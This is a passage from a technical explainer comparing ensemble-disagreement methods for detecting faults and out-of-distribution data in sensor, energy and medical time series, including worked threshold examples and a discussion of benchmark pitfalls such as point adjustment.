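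A fault can also cause the disagreement that hides it. A hot bearing can't do this on its own, because its temperature isn't an input to the networks. But a fault that also lowers the output power at a given wind speed gives the networks an unfamiliar combination of inputs. Suppose the fault produces a residual r and a spread of k × r between the members. The alarm then requires

r > 3.72 √(1.5² + k²r²)

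To trigger the alarm, the residual has to exceed 5.6 °C when k = 0 and 8.3 °C when k = 0.2. If k is above 1/3.72, or about 0.27, the threshold is always larger than the residual, so the alarm never goes off however hot the bearing gets. Anyone who divides residuals by the total uncertainty should therefore also set a fixed limit on the residual, above which the alarm goes off regardless of the disagreement.

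The method can also fail to stop false alarms, because if every member makes the same error in the cold, their spread stays small.

### Reporting that the detector can't tell

A detector can also report that its prediction is unreliable, without raising a fault alarm or implying that the machine is healthy. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this while trying to identify which part has failed.

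The system runs several tests, each sensitive to certain faults. Suppose one test responds to a leak or a blockage, and another to a blockage or a worn bearing. If only the first test raises an alarm, the fault could be either a leak or a blockage. If the second test then raises a false alarm, a blockage is the only single fault that explains both alarms, so the system wrongly rules out a leak. A missed alarm is less harmful here because it leaves the true fault among the possibilities. This is why Mohammadi and colleagues want to withhold a test result when the prediction behind it is doubtful.

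Each test uses an ensemble whose members predict a mean and a variance. With U for the variance of the members' means, r for the residual and σ for the total predicted standard deviation, the rule is:

- If U > ε, the reading is out of range.
- If U ≤ ε and |r| > 2.576σ, the system reports a fault.
- If U ≤ ε and |r| ≤ 2.576σ, there is no conclusion.

A small residual leads to "no conclusion" instead of "healthy" because a fault may not have affected the readings yet. The factor 2.576 gives a 1% false-alarm rate if the residuals follow the predicted bell curve. To set ε, the researchers exclude the 1% of training readings with the most disagreement and use the highest disagreement among the rest. New healthy readings will probably exceed this threshold more than 1% of the time, as with any threshold set on training data. The paper reports improvements on various diagnostic measures in several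 case studies.

The table compares the three approaches, using the bearing example for the large residual.

| Residual | Disagreement | Alarm on disagreement | Residual divided by total uncertainty | Rule with "out of range" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | No alarm | No alarm | No conclusion |
| Large | Low | No alarm | Alarm | Fault |
| Small | High | Alarm | No alarm | Out of range |
| Large | High | Alarm | No alarm | Out of range |

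The best choice depends on how often the disagreement comes from a fault. Suppose the members disagree strongly in 30 episodes a year, of which 28 are new healthy conditions and two are faults. An alarm on disagreement catches both faults and gives 28 false alarms. Dividing the residual avoids the false alarms but can miss both faults. The rule with "out of range" produces 30 notices, and somebody still has to find out which two are faults. Checking the notices takes as much work as checking 30 alarms, but the message is more accurate, and operators can respond differently, for example by inspecting the pump the same day instead of shutting it down.

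### How disagreement compares with other detectors

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) test disagreement fairly directly in *OOD-RL-Bench* by using the variance between predictions as the whole anomaly score. Their benchmark covers programs that learn to act by trial and error, and the experiment used one that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, a standard test environment. The program observes eight values, including position, speed and tilt, and chooses among four engine commands.

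The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. They introduced nine kinds of anomaly, each in 20 flights, starting at step 166. Five kinds changed the recorded observations after the flight: added noise, missing values, values shuffled over time, a sudden shift in their range, and a delay. The other four acted during the flight, so the program responded to them. In one, an engine command got stuck. In the other three, the spacecraft's movements became larger than normal, all the time, only when the main engine fired, or gradually.

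Several models learn to predict the next state from the current state and command, each trained on its own bootstrap sample of the normal flights. The disagreement score is the variance of their predictions, summed over the eight values.

Timing could distort the results, because scores can rise during a flight even if nothing is wrong. On normal flights, disagreement tended to be higher after step 166 than before it (AUROC about 0.67). Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each anomalous score with the score at the same step of a normal flight that started from the same seed. With this control, the AUROC of one detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

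The table shows averages over the nine anomalies. The false-alarm rate is FPR@95 with anomalies as the positive class. The delay is the number of steps before the detector's own alarm goes off, or 334 if it never does.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a probabilistic ensemble | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
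| Estimated density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |
| Distance from the normal mean | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
| Divergence of similar trajectories | 0.539 | 74.2% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum of deviations | 0.495 | 80.6% | 146 |

Disagreement did about as well as reconstruction error, and with 20 flights per anomaly, the small difference between them isn't strong evidence that either is better. Both did much worse than the best detector, which also uses an ensemble but measures how far its predictions are from the state that follows. It draws several predictions from each member and takes the smallest squared error. This score is a kind of residual, so it can respond as soon as the spacecraft moves unexpectedly. Disagreement depends only on the current state and command, so it rises only once the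 altered movement has led to an unfamiliar state.

The detector with the best AUROC was also the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, while most of the others used a high percentile, so the delays partly reflect how high each threshold was set. A lower threshold would make this detector faster but cause more false alarms.

False-alarm rates for disagreement also varied between anomalies, from 6% to 94%. Mittag and colleagues advise treating disagreement as "an epistemic-uncertainty proxy rather than a comprehensive anomaly score". Their results support this advice, but they come from one simulated environment and one trained program.

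The benchmark counts every change as an anomaly, so it doesn't test whether a detector can tell a fault from a healthy new condition. The larger movements, for example, could represent a different payload or a change in friction. A different payload can be healthy, while more friction may mean a part is wearing out. A detector with a perfect AUROC on this benchmark would raise an alarm for both.

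### Other sensor, energy and medical series

Few other experiments on time series separate disagreement from the benefit of averaging several networks. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026), for example, includes deep ensembles among its baselines because unfamiliar inputs should make the members disagree, but its anomaly score, the negative of the highest average class probability, doesn't isolate that disagreement. With two classes, if all five members give the first class a probability of 0.6, the score is the same as when three are certain of the first class and two are certain of the second, although the members disagree only in the second case.

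Disagreement seems to grow when a physical system moves away from its training conditions. *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) trained an ensemble on measurements from a quantum system with one value of the Rabi frequency, which measures how strongly the drive acts on the system. It then tested the ensemble on systems with other values. Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty almost always increased with the size of the change, and epistemic uncertainty increased most consistently. These results are averages over sets of measurements, so they don't show how well disagreement would classify a single measurement.

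*Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) compared deep ensembles with dropout and Bayesian neural networks on a widely used set of bearing recordings. The ensembles were best at detecting out-of-distribution data with both ways of setting the threshold, but noise made detection harder. The out-of-distribution data came from fault types, so uncertainty was a reason to raise an alarm. The turbine study used uncertainty for the opposite purpose, and an ensemble that does well at one task may do badly at the other.

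He, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *PrOuD*, studied the inverters of solar power plants, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current. Their method draws random samples to turn a forecast's uncertainty into a probability that the reading is an outlier, which gives an operator more information than a yes-or-no alarm. In one comparison, *PrOuD* had an AUROC of 0.974 with dropout in a single network, 0.972 with an ensemble of similar networks, and 0.867 with an ensemble of recurrent networks. The type of network evidently mattered more than using an ensemble. The method also uses the whole predicted distribution, so these results don't isolate the effect of disagreement.

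The broadest of these comparisons, *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025), tested eight detection methods, none of them ensembles, on 13 collections of time series, including handwriting, traffic and movement data. The researchers trained classifiers on half the classes in each collection and treated the other half as unfamiliar. This is harder than taking the unfamiliar series from a different collection, because heartbeats and factory readings, for example, differ in many obvious ways. Most methods did poorly. Even with the best of several ways of distorting the training series to get better features, the average AUROC across the methods was only 0.63. Methods that modelled the network's internal features did better than those based on its confidence. Because the confidence scores were weak, ensemble disagreement might help, but that would need testing.

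An early medical study used disagreement to decide which parts of an explanation to trust. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks to recognise heart attacks from heartbeats, and infections after surgery from daily blood tests. Each network gives every time step a relevance score, which measures its contribution to the prediction. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of these scores across the networks and removed the steps where it was above the average for that series. For one infected patient, this left only a rise in an inflammation marker around day 12 or 13, which doctors also associate with infection.

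Averaging also made the explanations more stable. For heartbeats, two separately trained networks shared 57% of their five most relevant steps, while two ensembles shared 82%. These figures measure the benefit of averaging, whereas removing uncertain steps was illustrated only with qualitative examples. The method also cannot flag an unusual patient, because it compares each step's uncertainty with the average for the same series. It therefore always removes some steps, even when the networks nearly agree everywhere, and gives no warning when they disagree about the whole series.

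More recent work on brain recordings suggests using separate scores for unfamiliar data and unreliable predictions. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, used two collections of electroencephalograms (EEGs), each from over 1,000 people. They altered the recordings to mimic errors that could happen in a hospital, such as swapped electrodes or the wrong sampling rate. Scores from a classifier's outputs and activations largely failed to detect these changes. Scores from a generative model, which learns the distribution of the recordings, did considerably better, especially for large changes.

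But both kinds of score helped predict when the classifier would be wrong, because many errors came from recordings that were familiar but difficult. Bomatter and Gouk recommend combining the two. They didn't test ensembles, so it is unclear which of the two jobs disagreement would do better on EEGs. For the pump, a similar combination would use a model of the normal readings to detect new conditions and the ensemble's uncertainty to decide how far to trust the predicted pressure.

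### Why benchmark scores need care

A high score on a time-series benchmark can be misleading even if the researchers ran the experiment correctly. In 2021, Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued that several popular benchmarks contain wrong labels and anomalies so obvious that a single line of code can find them. If the labels omit a real fault, detecting it counts as a false alarm, so a detector that misses the fault scores better than one that finds it.

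*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) checks for obvious anomalies by using the absolute value of each raw reading as the anomaly score. This baseline needs no training, yet it performed well. A benchmark where it works can't show whether an ensemble's disagreement is useful, because the anomalies can be found without a model.

Point adjustment, a common way of counting detections, can inflate scores much more. Anomalies in a series often last for many readings, and an operator may need only one alarm for each event. If a detector flags any reading in an event, point adjustment counts every reading in that event as detected, but it still counts false alarms one by one.

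Suppose a series has 100,000 readings, including 20 anomalous events of 300 readings each, and a detector flags 1% of all readings at random. It flags about 60 of the 6,000 anomalous readings and 940 normal ones, for an F1 of 0.02. But the chance that it flags at least one reading in a given event is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Point adjustment counts every reading in such an event as detected, which brings the total to about 5,700 anomalous readings and raises the F1 to 0.90.

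This is a particular concern for disagreement scores from small ensembles. A variance estimated from five members fluctuates a lot, so it has many chances to cross the threshold during a long event, and point adjustment counts the whole event as detected even if noise caused the crossing. Counting each event once gives long events less weight, but a random detector would still catch 95% of the events here. Researchers therefore also need to report how many false alarms a detector raises and compare the detector with random scores at the same alarm rate.

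TSB-AD, a benchmark from 2024, tried to fix these problems by selecting over 1,000 series from existing collections and removing those with doubtful labels. It also compared the measures and recommended one that summarises precision and recall over many thresholds, allows for small errors in timing and does not use point adjustment. In its tests, simple statistical methods often did as well as neural networks or better, so an ensemble needs to beat both simple baselines and other networks.

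Even with better labels, testing whether a detector can tell new conditions from faults requires healthy data from conditions outside the training set, which most benchmarks don't label separately. The pump's operators can build such a test from the operating condition they left out of training. They would add artificial faults, such as a gradual loss of pressure, to some held-out readings from both the familiar and omitted conditions. For each way of using disagreement, they would then count the false alarms and missed faults in the omitted condition. If dividing disagreement by total uncertainty removes 20 false alarms but makes the detector miss five of ten faults, they can decide whether that is worth it for their pump.
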